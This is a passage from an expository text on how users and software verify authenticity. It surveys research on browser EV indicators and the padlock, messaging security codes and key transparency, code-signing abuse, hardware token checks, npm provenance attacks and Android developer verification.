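Thompson and colleagues then used surveys to study what the browser data could not show, including whether people would notice an impostor like Carroll's Stripe. In the first survey, 1,242 people in the US and UK saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. The company name beside the address carried the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Most people felt comfortable logging in, and the code made no significant difference. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group found the code odd. One person who noticed the Mexican code wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

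A second survey, of 595 people, compared two designs from Apple's browser, Safari. The older one showed the company name, and the newer one showed the site's domain in green. Again, people felt about equally comfortable with both. Some who saw only the company name were uneasy because they could not see the web address.

The address itself was no more effective in a third survey, of 1,180 Americans, who saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The end of that address, tinyurl.com, is the part that matters, because whoever controls that domain can put anything in front of it. The survey tested Chrome's existing address display and six alternatives that used colour or spacing meant to draw attention to that part. When the researchers asked which website this was, 85% of people said Google and 13% correctly gave the address. None of the designs made people significantly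 less comfortable about logging in. One respondent felt "very comfortable" because the address looked the way a Google page's should.

The three surveys covered 14 versions of the address bar, including a few existing designs for comparison. People answering questions about comfort are presumably more alert than people who just want to pay a bill, so Thompson and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how much such indicators influence anyone. A larger survey might still find small effects.

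### Noticing what is not there

A customer on a fake bank's site would have to notice that the company name was missing, remember that the real bank's site displays one, and let this outweigh a page that otherwise looks right. Most respondents judged the page itself, which a forger can copy. They mentioned that they knew the company or that the layout was simple, and one liked the "comfortable amount of white space".

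The 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, which also tested warnings on a bank's site, had found the same weakness. According to their abstract, which McCormick (2007) of the bank Wells Fargo sent to a web standards mailing list, nobody withheld a password when the researchers removed the signs of encryption. The researchers then removed the picture that each customer had chosen to recognise the real site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in.

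Company names were even easier to overlook because most honest sites never displayed one. In a survey of popular websites, Stebila (2010), *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, found that only 8% of login pages had an EV certificate. The security writer Troy Hunt points out in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that Amazon and eBay do without one. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, dropped its EV certificates, and a customer who noticed that day that the name was gone would have been wrong to suspect a fake site. To use the name properly, people would have needed to remember which of their sites displayed one and keep track of any changes.

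A warning page interrupts users when something is wrong, so it doesn't depend on their memory. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browser makers focus on such warnings, for instance when an address looks suspiciously like a popular one.

### The certificate sellers' reply

Chrome moved the company name into Page Info on 10 September 2019, according to PKI Consortium. *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, published by Chromium, the project behind Chrome, explains that the indicator did not protect users as intended, took up space and could display confusing company names. It also conflicted with a plan to treat secure connections as normal and stop highlighting them. Chromium concedes that no single study proves the indicator useless or impossible to improve, and says it based its decision on the research as a whole. Safari had dropped the name a year earlier. Thayer (2019) announced that Mozilla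 would do the same as Chrome in Firefox that October, and noted that Microsoft's Edge no longer showed the name either.

The certificate sellers wanted browsers to improve the indicator and teach people to use it. They argued that some users do look at it and that others may start when something seems suspicious. They wrote that people notice a missing seat belt at once because seat belts are everywhere and always the same, and that browser makers could make a company indicator just as consistent. They also objected that users would now have to depend on the web address, which Google's own researchers had said people find hard to understand. The survey with the tinyurl.com address supports this objection. Phishing filters also miss some sites. The sellers cite a test in which Google's filter blocked about 79% of phishing sites at first and 95% after two days, by which time most such sites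 had shut down.

Their main argument was that sites with EV certificates are seldom malicious. *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, a Georgia Tech study by Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), is one source for this claim. It compared 2,604,344 domains that had EV certificates with several lists of suspicious domains. Malware had contacted 271 of them, 108 were on blacklists, and 3 had links to people active on criminal forums, for a total of 382, or 0.0147%.

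Sectigo, a large certificate authority that sponsored the study, announced a 99.987% likelihood that a site with such a certificate is not associated with common forms of online crime. That figure comes from a test in which Saltaformaggio and Konte mistakenly subtracted the observed rate of bad domains from the 0.013% threshold, instead of the reverse. They concluded that the true rate was below 0.013%, but the rate in their own data is above it. The correct share of unflagged domains is 99.985%, so the error makes almost no practical difference.

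The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The blacklists contained only 90,953 domains. If 100 million sites had ordinary certificates, more than 99.9% of them would also have passed, even if they included all the other blacklisted domains. But many of the 382 flagged domains look innocent, including the Finnish parliament's site, an Apple download server and a careers site for the Bank of Montreal. The true rate of malicious EV sites may therefore be lower than the study found.

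The sellers also had a source with a proper comparison, a study from Aachen by Drury and Meyer (2019), in *Certified Phishing*. As PKI Consortium quotes the figures, 7% of the harmless sites had EV certificates but only 0.4% of the phishing sites did. A site with a company name was therefore much more likely to be honest, by a factor of 7/0.4, or about 17. But a potential victim is nearly always looking at a site without one, and for such a site the calculation is

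$$\frac{P(\text{no name} \mid \text{phishing})}{P(\text{no name} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{0.996}{0.93} \approx 1.07$$

If a user thought there was a 1% chance that a link led to a phishing site, seeing a company name should lower that to about 0.06%, and seeing no name should raise it only to 1.07%. She is right to pay almost no attention to a missing name unless she knows that this particular site should have one.

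So the sellers were probably right about the websites, but their figures do not refute the finding about users. Phishers may avoid EV certificates because the checks deter them, as the sellers believe. They may also see no reason to pay for one if people type in their passwords without it, as the field experiment suggests they do. Saltaformaggio and Konte conclude that users benefit from noticing the indicator, but they did not study users. The financial interests do not settle the matter either way, since everyone who wrote up the field experiment worked for Google.

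Thompson and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which Internet Explorer's version of the indicator did not help 27 people spot fake sites, even after they had received instruction. In another small study, half the participants noticed a redesigned indicator, but only a few seemed to use it in their decisions.

### The end of the lock

Google kept the padlock for another four years. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace it with an icon of two sliders, like those on many settings menus. Only 14% of the million most popular sites supported encryption in 2013, but by 2023 almost every page that Chrome loaded was encrypted, so the lock no longer marked anything unusual. Nearly all phishing sites displayed it, and only 11% of people in Google's research understood precisely what it meant. Many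 users also didn't know they could click the lock to change a site's permissions. Google's engineers thought that the sliders looked more clickable and that they did not imply a site was trustworthy. Chrome would continue to label unencrypted pages as insecure.

People do sometimes notice a missing padlock. In their survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar but honest online shop and asked how trustworthy it seemed. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw the sliders and 50% of those who saw no icon. Among those who saw the sliders, 23% mentioned the missing padlock, and only about a fifth of them would have continued. This fits the sellers' seat-belt argument, since the padlock, unlike the company name, was on nearly every site. But the researchers had just asked about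 trust, and they suspect that people think about the lock less in real browsing. When Google tested a neutral icon on actual users in 2021, it saw no sign of confusion, and people opened the panel behind the icon more often.

Every version of the survey showed the same honest shop, so noticing the missing padlock did not help anyone judge it. The researchers then showed everyone the panel behind the icon, with its message that the connection was secure. A fake shop with a free certificate would have displayed the same message. Among people who had seen the sliders and mentioned the missing padlock, the share willing to buy rose from 21% to 78% after they saw the panel.

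## Comparing security codes in private messaging

Browsers check website certificates for their users, but private messaging software has often left part of the checking to senders. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, published in 1999, showed that this could fail badly in an experiment with PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and a secret key, which she needs to read it.

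The researchers gave twelve people 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to the five members of a political campaign team. All twelve used email regularly, and none could explain public keys beforehand. Only four sent the team a correctly encrypted message. Seven encrypted with their own public keys, so the recipients could not read the result, and one created a new pair of keys for each team member. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them apparently believed that PGP had encrypted it automatically.

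Eight people fetched the team's keys from a public server, but only three worried whether the keys were genuine. One noticed that the campaign manager had signed them all and sensibly took that as evidence. Nobody used the labels PGP displayed to help with this decision.

Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal prevent most of these mistakes by creating and fetching keys automatically. Their messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the phones at either end should be able to read them. But users still get each other's keys from the company's server, and few ask whether those keys are the right ones.

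### A false key and a 60-digit code

Suppose Nadia wants to write to Ben. Her phone asks the server for Ben's public key, and a dishonest or hacked server sends its own key instead. It also gives Ben's phone a false key for Nadia. When Nadia writes, the server can decrypt her message, read it, encrypt it again with Ben's real key and pass it on. It can do the same with his replies, and the chat looks normal on both phones. Fischer, Keil and colleagues note in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* that there is no public evidence of WhatsApp ever trying this.

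Nadia and Ben can expose the swap by comparing key fingerprints, which are short codes that their phones compute by hashing the keys. Signal calls this code a safety number, and WhatsApp calls it a security code. Both have 60 digits, 30 from each person's key. The two phones show the same digits if nobody has interfered, because they hold the same keys, but the digits differ if the server has swapped the keys.

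Nadia and Ben have to compare their codes over a channel the server doesn't control. They can meet and scan the QR codes on each other's screens, or read the digits aloud over the phone. If Ben sent his code through the chat, the server could replace it with the one on Nadia's screen.

Reading out 60 digits is tedious, so suppose they compare only 8, all from Ben's half. An attacker can generate keys until one produces the same 8 digits. Each key has a 1 in 10^8 chance, so this takes about 100 million tries on average. As Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) explain in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, the apps make each try more expensive by hashing 5,200 times:

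$$10^8 \times 5200 = 5.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ hashes}$$

At a billion hashes a second, that takes less than nine minutes. Matching all 30 digits of Ben's half would take more than 10^17 years.

Comparing the first four and last four digits would be much worse, because they come from different keys. The attacker could search for the two false keys separately, which would take about 10,000 tries each, or 20,000 in total, instead of 100 million. The attacker would have to guess in advance which digits people will look at, but Turner and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that attention is highest at the start of a code, and several researchers suspect that people also favour the end.

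### Who compares, and how accurately

Hardly anyone seems to compare codes unprompted. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 15 of the 18 participants had never checked a contact's safety number in any app. Turner and colleagues describe a similar inquiry at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. Staff could not recall anyone ever using another channel to check the fingerprints that protect remote logins to servers.

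People often fail to compare security codes even when they are trying to be careful. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger while making sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. Twelve pairs received only a general warning about threats, and they completed the code comparison in 14% of attempts. Most made video calls or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These are good ways to recognise a friend, but they do not detect a server in the middle, which can pass on the friend's real answers while reading everything.

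Another 24 pairs first read slides telling them that they needed to compare a "key", though not how. Their success rate was 79%. It was highest in Viber, at 96%, where the app starts a phone call and shows the code during it. Across the three apps, people took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the comparison and another 7.8 to complete it. (USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) corrected the paper's claim that the apps differed significantly in how long the search took.)

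People with technical training often fail too. Vaziripour and colleagues summarise a study of Signal in which only 7 of 28 computer scientists authenticated the other person. Eight could not find the code comparison, and four clicked through the warning.

As with certificate warnings, skipping the check may be reasonable. Fischer and colleagues cite an argument by Wu and others that attacks are so rare, and comparing codes so much trouble, that even an ordinary user who understands the threat can sensibly skip the comparison. A researcher who tried comparing codes in daily life also found it socially awkward. Herley makes a similar argument about security advice, and both arguments are weaker for dissidents.

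People who compare security codes often miss small differences, especially in long codes. Turner and colleagues showed 162 people 20 pairs of codes each. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed only in one group of five digits just after the middle. People missed 13% of these near matches when the codes had 20 digits, 31% when they had 40, and 43.5% when they had 60. Nearly a third of those comparing 60-digit codes missed all four near matches. People wrongly rejected only 2% of identical 60-digit codes.

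Turner and colleagues conclude that Signal's and WhatsApp's codes provide considerably less security than people assume. They seem right about human attention, but the near match they tested at 60 digits requires a key that matches 25 of the 30 digits in one half, and finding one would take more than a trillion years at a billion hashes a second. A realistic attacker would have to accept more mismatched digits, which more people would notice. The 20-digit near match takes about half a second at that speed, so the shorter code, though easier to compare, is much easier to attack.

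The format of the code also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues recruited 1,047 people online to compare a code on a business card with one on a phone. Each code represented 112 bits of data, and the simulated attacker could match 80 of them, including those at both ends.

| Format | Example | Attacks missed | Average time |
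|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f) | 18e2 55fd b51b | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Digits | 2016 507 6420 | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from a large list | bates talking duke | 5.8% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer. | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

Sentences did significantly better than digits or hexadecimal, though their lead over the word list could be due to chance. Participants also found sentences easier to use, but tended to consider the more complicated-looking codes more secure. Digits have the advantage of being readable in almost any language. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) found an even wider range in a separate experiment with 661 people, described in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*. Simulated attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the best design and 72% against the worst.

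All these figures may overstate how well people compare codes in real life. One in five of Turner's code pairs was a near match, whereas most users will never see one. In a pilot study, Dechand and colleagues found that people who often saw attacks became better at spotting them.

### Sending the files to an impostor

In another approach, called social authentication, a contact proves that he controls a familiar online account, so people don't have to compare codes. In the SOAP protocol, Ben logs in to his account with a company such as Microsoft, which signs a statement linking the account to the chat's safety number. Nadia's phone checks the signature and the number, so she only has to decide whether the account is really Ben's.

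An earlier study, which Häring and colleagues summarise, tested a similar idea on 21 pairs of people. The participants rated it easier than meeting in person or making a phone call, and took an average of 34 seconds to verify each other. But nobody attacked them, so the study could not show whether they would notice an impostor.

Häring and colleagues had each participant play a whistleblower in an authoritarian state, with secret files to send over Signal and the business cards of three journalists. One card had a safety number, one a QR code, and one a list of online accounts. Participants received €15, plus €3 for each correct decision about a journalist, but a single wrong decision cost them the whole bonus. In the scenario, the government had intercepted all three chats, so the only correct choice was to send nothing.

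In a pilot with nine computer science students, four sent the files to an impostor, three of them because they accepted a lookalike account. The researchers then limited the choice of companies, made the app flag any account that differed from the one the user had typed in, and repeated the experiment with 18 new people. Six sent files to an impostor, and a seventh ran out of time just before doing so. Only one of these seven failures was due to social authentication. That participant had clicked "Mark Anne as verified" without reading it, and was surprised to see this on the recording afterwards.

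Four of the others had seen that the codes did not match. They then asked the supposed journalists to explain, and the impostors sent the code from the current chat, which naturally matched the one on the participant's screen. One impostor said that he had reinstalled Signal. All four were convinced. (Of the remaining two, one gambled on earning the bonus, and the other was too stressed to think clearly.)

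A test of how accurately people compare digits would not detect these failures. The four noticed the difference, but they didn't know why the code had to come from outside the chat, and they wanted to finish the task. Häring and colleagues observed that participants looked for a way to send the files rather than a reason not to. The researchers suggest that Signal could warn people who try to exchange safety numbers in a chat.

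The attack also changed the results for social authentication. Participants rated it harder to use than the other two methods and trusted it least, although they made the fewest mistakes with it. The lower number of mistakes is weak evidence that it is safer, because the experiment had only 18 participants and used cards that steered them towards a different method for each journalist. Neither study measured whether people trusted genuine journalists more than impostors, since this experiment included only impostors and the earlier study included none.

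### Letting the app check

Many people would rather leave key checking to somebody else. Vaziripour and colleagues cite research by Bai and others on encrypted email, in which people recognised that exchanging keys by hand was more secure but preferred a central server that was easier to use and "good enough". Key transparency aims to keep the server but make it harder for its operator to hand out false keys. The app checks the keys against a public log, so users don't have to read out digits.

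Fischer and colleagues describe how this worked in WhatsApp in early 2025. Every minute, the company published a short number that committed it to its whole directory of phone numbers and public keys. When Nadia started a check, her phone requested proof that the key it held for Ben was in that directory, and that the directory listed the right key for her. Cloudflare, an outside internet company, checked that WhatsApp had made only permitted changes to the directory and had published only one version for each minute, then signed the result.

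If the server gives Nadia a false key for Ben and leaves it out of the directory, Nadia's check will fail. If the server lists the false key, Ben's phone will find the wrong entry for him when he runs a check. Nadia and Ben therefore both need to run a check to rule out an attack at that moment. WhatsApp did not yet let users look up past keys, so a server could have listed a false key for Ben and restored the real one before he checked.

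In 2025 Fischer and colleagues published interviews with 16 WhatsApp users in Germany, half of them recruited through the researchers' friends and family. Each participant added a new contact and ran the security code check before sending that contact a credit card number. The researchers did not explain the check, because WhatsApp's users would not get an explanation either.

Most participants felt no more secure afterwards. One thought the check was too fast to be doing much, and another called it "mimicry". Some felt a little safer, including one who was reassured by the green colour and the lock. A few felt less safe. One of them had assumed that WhatsApp always encrypted messages, but now thought the check had switched encryption on and earlier messages had been readable. This new belief was false, and it may lead such a person to move to a less secure channel. Several participants already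 used email or ordinary phone calls for anything sensitive.

The sceptics were wrong about the check, but they could not have found that out from their phones. WhatsApp wrote the app that runs the check and displays the result, and it does not publish the app's source code. The company could deceive its users by making the app show a green lock whatever the log contained. Comparing codes by hand has the same weakness, because the app also computes and displays the digits.

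Key transparency reduces how much users must trust the server that hands out keys, but it adds some dependence on the auditor and on the service that signs each version of the directory. Anyone can audit the directory, so users need only one honest auditor. But WhatsApp chooses the signing service, and in early 2025 Cloudflare was both the only auditor and the only signing service.

Fischer and colleagues argue that the log can also protect people who never use it, because a server operator who could be caught at any time has a reason to behave. They recommend that WhatsApp run the checks automatically and interrupt users only when one fails. This would spare people a confusing screen, and the two sides would no longer have to remember to check. But it would bring back false alarms, since every check fails if the outside service is unavailable. Some participants said they would not know what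 to do after a failure, and Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the right advice is not obvious.

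## Signatures on software

A messaging app can protect its users only if it is the app its maker released. Phones and computers check this with code signatures. The developer signs the finished program with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the developer's name. Developers can sign other files the same way, including those that hold an AI model.

A valid code signature shows that whoever controls a particular key signed this exact program, and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the program is harmless. Companies that make adware often have genuine certificates in their own names. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million harmful or unwanted Windows files with certificates from publicly trusted authorities for *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. About 88% were adware and similar programs, which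 annoy people or invade their privacy but do less damage than a virus.

A program's signature also has to outlast its certificate. A website's certificate only needs to be valid on the day of a visit, but people may still run a program ten years after its release. A developer can therefore send the program's hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. The signature then stays valid after the certificate expires, as long as the developer signed before the expiry date.

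### Two downloads

Suppose Nadia downloads a photo editor from a small company's website to a Windows computer. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) describes the checks that follow. Microsoft's SmartScreen service assesses the publisher's reputation. A well-known company's program triggers no warning, but a new company has no reputation yet, so even its correctly signed program may trigger one. In 2017 a company could skip this stage by buying an extended validation (EV) certificate. If the installer then asks for administrator rights, Windows shows a box with the publisher's name, or a message that the publisher is unknown if the signature is missing or invalid. If Nadia clicks "Yes", Windows makes no further checks.

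Before Nadia downloads a program for her Mac, the company that makes it sends it to Apple, which scans it automatically for malware and issues a signed ticket if it finds none. Apple calls this notarisation. When Nadia first opens the program, macOS checks the signature and looks for the ticket. It then shows a message that the program came from the internet and that Apple found no malicious software in it, with an "Open" button. Without a ticket, macOS blocks the program unless she overrides the block in the system settings.

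Microsoft and Apple have both added a check to the signature because Nadia can't answer her real question from the signature alone. SmartScreen's score is the kind of track record Goldman recommended, but Microsoft keeps it for Nadia. It puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and a thief who signs with an established company's key benefits from that company's reputation. Apple's scan is more like an expert's opinion, and it can miss malware that Apple has not learned to recognise.

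### Malware with valid signatures

The best-known theft of signing keys involved Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Since Windows Vista, Microsoft has required a trusted signature on drivers, the programs that control hardware. Windows accepted Stuxnet's drivers because they were signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies, one of them Realtek.

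To find out how common such signatures were in ordinary malware, Kim and colleagues started with files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers. About 1 in 67 of these files carried a signature. After setting aside adware and doubtful cases, they had 189 correctly signed programs that at least 20 antivirus products identified as malicious. The signatures came from 111 certificates.

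Kim and colleagues had to infer how attackers got the certificates used to sign malware. If a certificate appeared on harmless programs as well as malware, they generally concluded that someone had stolen its key. If it appeared only on malware, they checked whether the company named in it existed.

| Likely cause | Certificates | Share later revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 72 | 15% |
| Virus on a developer's computer | 3 | not given |
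| Certificate obtained in another company's name | 22 | 41% |
| Certificate obtained through a shell company | 5 | 80% |
| Not determined | 9 | not given |

They wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys seemed stolen. Eight replied, all confirming that the certificates were theirs. Five had not known about the malware. One said that all its developers could use the machines that stored its signing keys. One apparent case of impersonation involved a certificate in the name of a Korean delivery company.

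Induc, the virus in the second row, inserted itself into programs as developers compiled them, so the developers signed and shipped it themselves. Symantec's data showed Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which were developers' machines.

Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate, but they had done so for only 27 of the 111. Timestamps complicate the decision, because the authority has to choose a date after which the key's signatures no longer count. For the Realtek certificate, it chose the date on which the attackers had signed Stuxnet, which also invalidated harmless Realtek programs signed later. For seven other certificates, the chosen date was too late, and the malware's signatures remained valid after the revocation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues also found in *The Broken Shield* (2018) that users' computers sometimes don't receive notice of a revocation and go on accepting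 the certificate.

Some antivirus products did not check signatures properly. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras copied signatures from other files onto known ransomware to make ten test files. A copied signature cannot match the hash of a different program, so any correct check would reject it. But 34 products that had recognised the original ransomware missed at least one of the test files. The researchers think these products use signatures to decide which files to scan, to avoid slowing the computer down. The fault was in the security software, so users could not have prevented it by being more careful.

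Criminals also buy certificates from underground sellers. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found in *Issued for Abuse* that some of the demand came from malware authors who needed to get past SmartScreen. This suggests SmartScreen was hindering them, though it also raised the resale value of certificates.

Zhao and colleagues show that the problem has persisted. Authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that signed malware in their collection, and Windows presents such malware as the work of a verified developer. The researchers could establish how attackers had obtained the certificate in only about 600 of 23,252 cases involving trusted authorities, so the causes are less clear than they appear in the 2017 table. They also collected only malicious files, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how likely a signed program is to be malicious.

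### Checks left to the user

Some developers publish a hash beside the download so that users can hash the file they received and compare the two hashes. This catches a file altered on another server, but a hacker who controls the developer's own website can replace both the file and the hash.

A PGP signature avoids that weakness, because the hacker would also need the developer's secret key. But the user needs the matching public key, and often can't get it. In 2023 the security engineer William Woodruff examined three years of PGP signatures on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They came from 1,069 keys, of which he could meaningfully verify only 36%. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures within days.

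People who buy hardware security tokens, such as YubiKeys or the "hardware wallets" that store cryptocurrency keys, also have to check the physical device, because an attacker could swap or alter it before it reaches them. Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues, in *On the Usability of Authenticity Checks for Hardware Security Tokens* (2021), examined nine such devices and found no combination of checks that would stop every such attack. For instance, a token can confirm that its own software is genuine, but this doesn't reveal an extra chip soldered inside.

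Manufacturers disagreed about what a trustworthy token should look like. Yubico moulds its tokens in solid plastic so that nobody can add parts. Two of the wallets open easily so that owners can compare the inside with photographs, but this also makes them easier to tamper with. Six of the nine devices came with holographic stickers. The stickers gave no real protection against any of the attacks, because a hairdryer removes them and new ones are easy to buy.

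The researchers also surveyed 62 wallet owners, 66 YubiKey owners and 66 smartphone owners. Among wallet owners, 51% said they had checked their device by hand, as did 41% of YubiKey owners. More of them, 74% of wallet owners and 65% of YubiKey owners, said undamaged packaging had increased their trust. Only 39% of wallet owners and 45% of YubiKey owners knew that the stickers were useless. About a third of both groups saw no benefit in the solid plastic, which does make tampering harder.

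Two-thirds of the respondents worked in IT, so the general public would probably do worse. The automatic checks also caused confusion, with 38% of the wallet owners believing that these would detect altered hardware, which they can't. Attacks of this kind are rare and most of the tokens were presumably genuine, so the owners were right to trust them, though often for the wrong reasons. Pfeffer and colleagues recommend that tokens run their checks automatically and show the owner the result, and that any check left to the owner be a compulsory part of setup.

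### A record of how a package was made

Most modern programs include hundreds of packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published for anyone to use. A developer can read a package's source code on a site such as GitHub, but the package she downloads from a library such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, might contain different code. Build provenance is meant to connect the two through a signed record of which source code and which automated pipeline produced the package. An impostor who publishes a lookalike package cannot produce a record that names the real project's source.

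In May 2026 an attacker published malicious packages with valid provenance under the name of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these the first malicious npm packages with such records. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for build provenance, explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker made a copy of TanStack's source code, added malicious code, and submitted it to the project as a proposed change. One of TanStack's automated routines ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
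2. The code planted altered files in a cache, a store of components that the project's routines share to save time. The routine that publishes new releases used the same cache.
3. When that routine next ran, it loaded the altered files. They searched the build machine's memory and found the temporary token that identified the routine to npm.
4. The malicious code used the token to publish packages and to get signed provenance for them.

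OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and keys for cloud services. If the victim also maintained packages on npm, the program infected and republished those too, which spread the malware to more than 170 packages. The software company Grafana Labs was one victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' systems.

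The provenance correctly named TanStack's source code, its release routine and the GitHub machine that ran it, so a developer who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the packages. But the provenance could not show that somebody else's code had been running inside the routine.

Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, wrote on the day of the attack that the packages had provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA's standard. SLSA disputes this, saying npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds apart, so that one cannot plant files in another's cache or reach the signing key. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the correction seems right, because the attack depended on things that Level 3 forbids. The mistake shows how easily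 even specialists can read too much into a valid record. Level 3 would still require trust. On GitHub, developers reach it by using a shared build routine, and must trust whoever controls that routine.

Other evidence did point to the attack. Both runs of the release routine ended in failure, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running. An automatic alert for that combination could have caught the problem within minutes. Independent groups could also have built the package from the same source on their own machines. Their copies would not have contained the malware, so they would have differed visibly from the published version.

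TanStack had no such alert. It learned of the attack from outside researchers, InfoQ (2026) reports. Linsley (2026) writes in *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account, that one of them raised the alarm publicly within 20 minutes. Kurmi credits the detection to StepSecurity's AI tool for analysing packages, which the company sells.

Six weeks earlier, an attacker had published two malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, without any provenance. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, describes how the attacker invited one of its maintainers to a video call with a fake company and told him during the call to install an update. The update gave the attacker control of the maintainer's computer and, through it, his npm account, which the attacker used to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 directly.

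The previous release, 1.14.0, had a provenance record linking it to axios's official pipeline, and 1.14.1 had none. Anyone who looked could have seen the difference, but npm had no rule to reject a package for lacking provenance when the project normally supplied it (VentureBeat, 2026). The malicious versions stayed up for about three hours.

A missing record resembles the missing company name in the browser, except that software can easily keep track of what the last release had. A rule that rejects a release with no record when the previous one had it would have stopped axios version 1.14.1. It would probably have let 0.30.4 through, because axios still published its older 0.x series with an ordinary password-like token, so a missing record was normal there.

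Tafani-Dereeper recommends a simpler defence, a "cooldown" setting that makes a developer's tools ignore new releases for a while. With a cooldown of even one day, her tools would have skipped the axios releases until npm had removed them, and she would have heard about TanStack before installing anything. A cooldown protects her even if she doesn't understand provenance, but it relies on other people to examine new packages promptly, and it delays urgent security fixes.

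### Informing users or blocking by default

Windows shows Nadia a box with the publisher's name and leaves the decision to her. She has to recognise the name and know that a valid signature doesn't make a program safe. Blocking by default requires much less of her. Windows blocks unsigned drivers and macOS blocks programs without Apple's ticket, whether or not the user has heard of code signing. The browser studies support this approach, since Chrome's redesigned warning changed what people did, while displaying the company name had little effect.

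However, a block stops only software that breaks its rule. Stuxnet satisfied the rule on drivers, and a rule requiring valid provenance would have let every malicious TanStack package through. The company that owns the platform usually writes the rule and decides who meets it. Critics object that this lets the company shut out software for reasons unrelated to safety.

Google's new rule for Android phones has made this objection more urgent. Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from outside Google's store. In 2025, Google announced that apps on certified Android devices would have to come from developers whose identity it had verified (Android Developers Blog, 2025). The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Android Developers, the first phase covers installations from seven app stores, including Google's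 and Samsung's. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that Google will extend the rule worldwide in January 2027. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rule will then apply wherever an app comes from.

People can still install an app from an unverified developer through what Google calls the "advanced flow". They must switch on a hidden menu for developers, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and confirm several more times (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live*). The wait is presumably meant to thwart fraudsters who talk a victim through an installation over the phone. Experts can also install apps from a connected computer. Apps already on the phone keep working, but updating one from an unverified developer requires one of these workarounds.

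Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects in *Your phone is about to stop being yours* that developers will have to register with Google, sign its contract, pay a fee and hand over government identification. It reports that F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, calls the rule an "existential threat". A developer whose app helps dissidents might have good reasons not to give her name to a company that governments can pressure.

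The advanced flow is an opt-out, so the campaign is wrong to say there will be "no opt-out". But it is for users, and developers who refuse to register will probably lose most of their audience. If one extra link and a change of colours led millions of Chrome users to turn back, a restart and a day's wait should deter many more. That will protect some people from fraud but also keep some away from harmless apps.

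Google's main argument is that sideloading is dangerous. According to news summaries of a post on the Android Developers Blog (2026), 90 times more malware comes from sideloaded sources than from Google's own store. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures the size of the problem, not how much of it identity checks would solve. Verification shows who registered an app, which should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. But certificate authorities also checked identities, and criminals got past them with stolen keys, other companies' names and shell companies. The rule has been in force for only two months, too short a time to judge its effect on fraud.

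Siddiqui reports that switching off the developer menu after completing the advanced flow does not restore the block, so someone who uses the flow for one trusted app loses that protection against later apps.

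## Elections that voters can verify

Browser and phone makers decide how much checking to leave to their users. In Germany, a court has ruled on who must be able to check an election.

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, about two million people voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys on a panel that looked like the ballot paper, and the machine stored her choice only on a removable memory module. When voting ended, the machine counted the stored votes and displayed the totals. A federal institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing company secrets. Two citizens challenged the election.

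### What the court required

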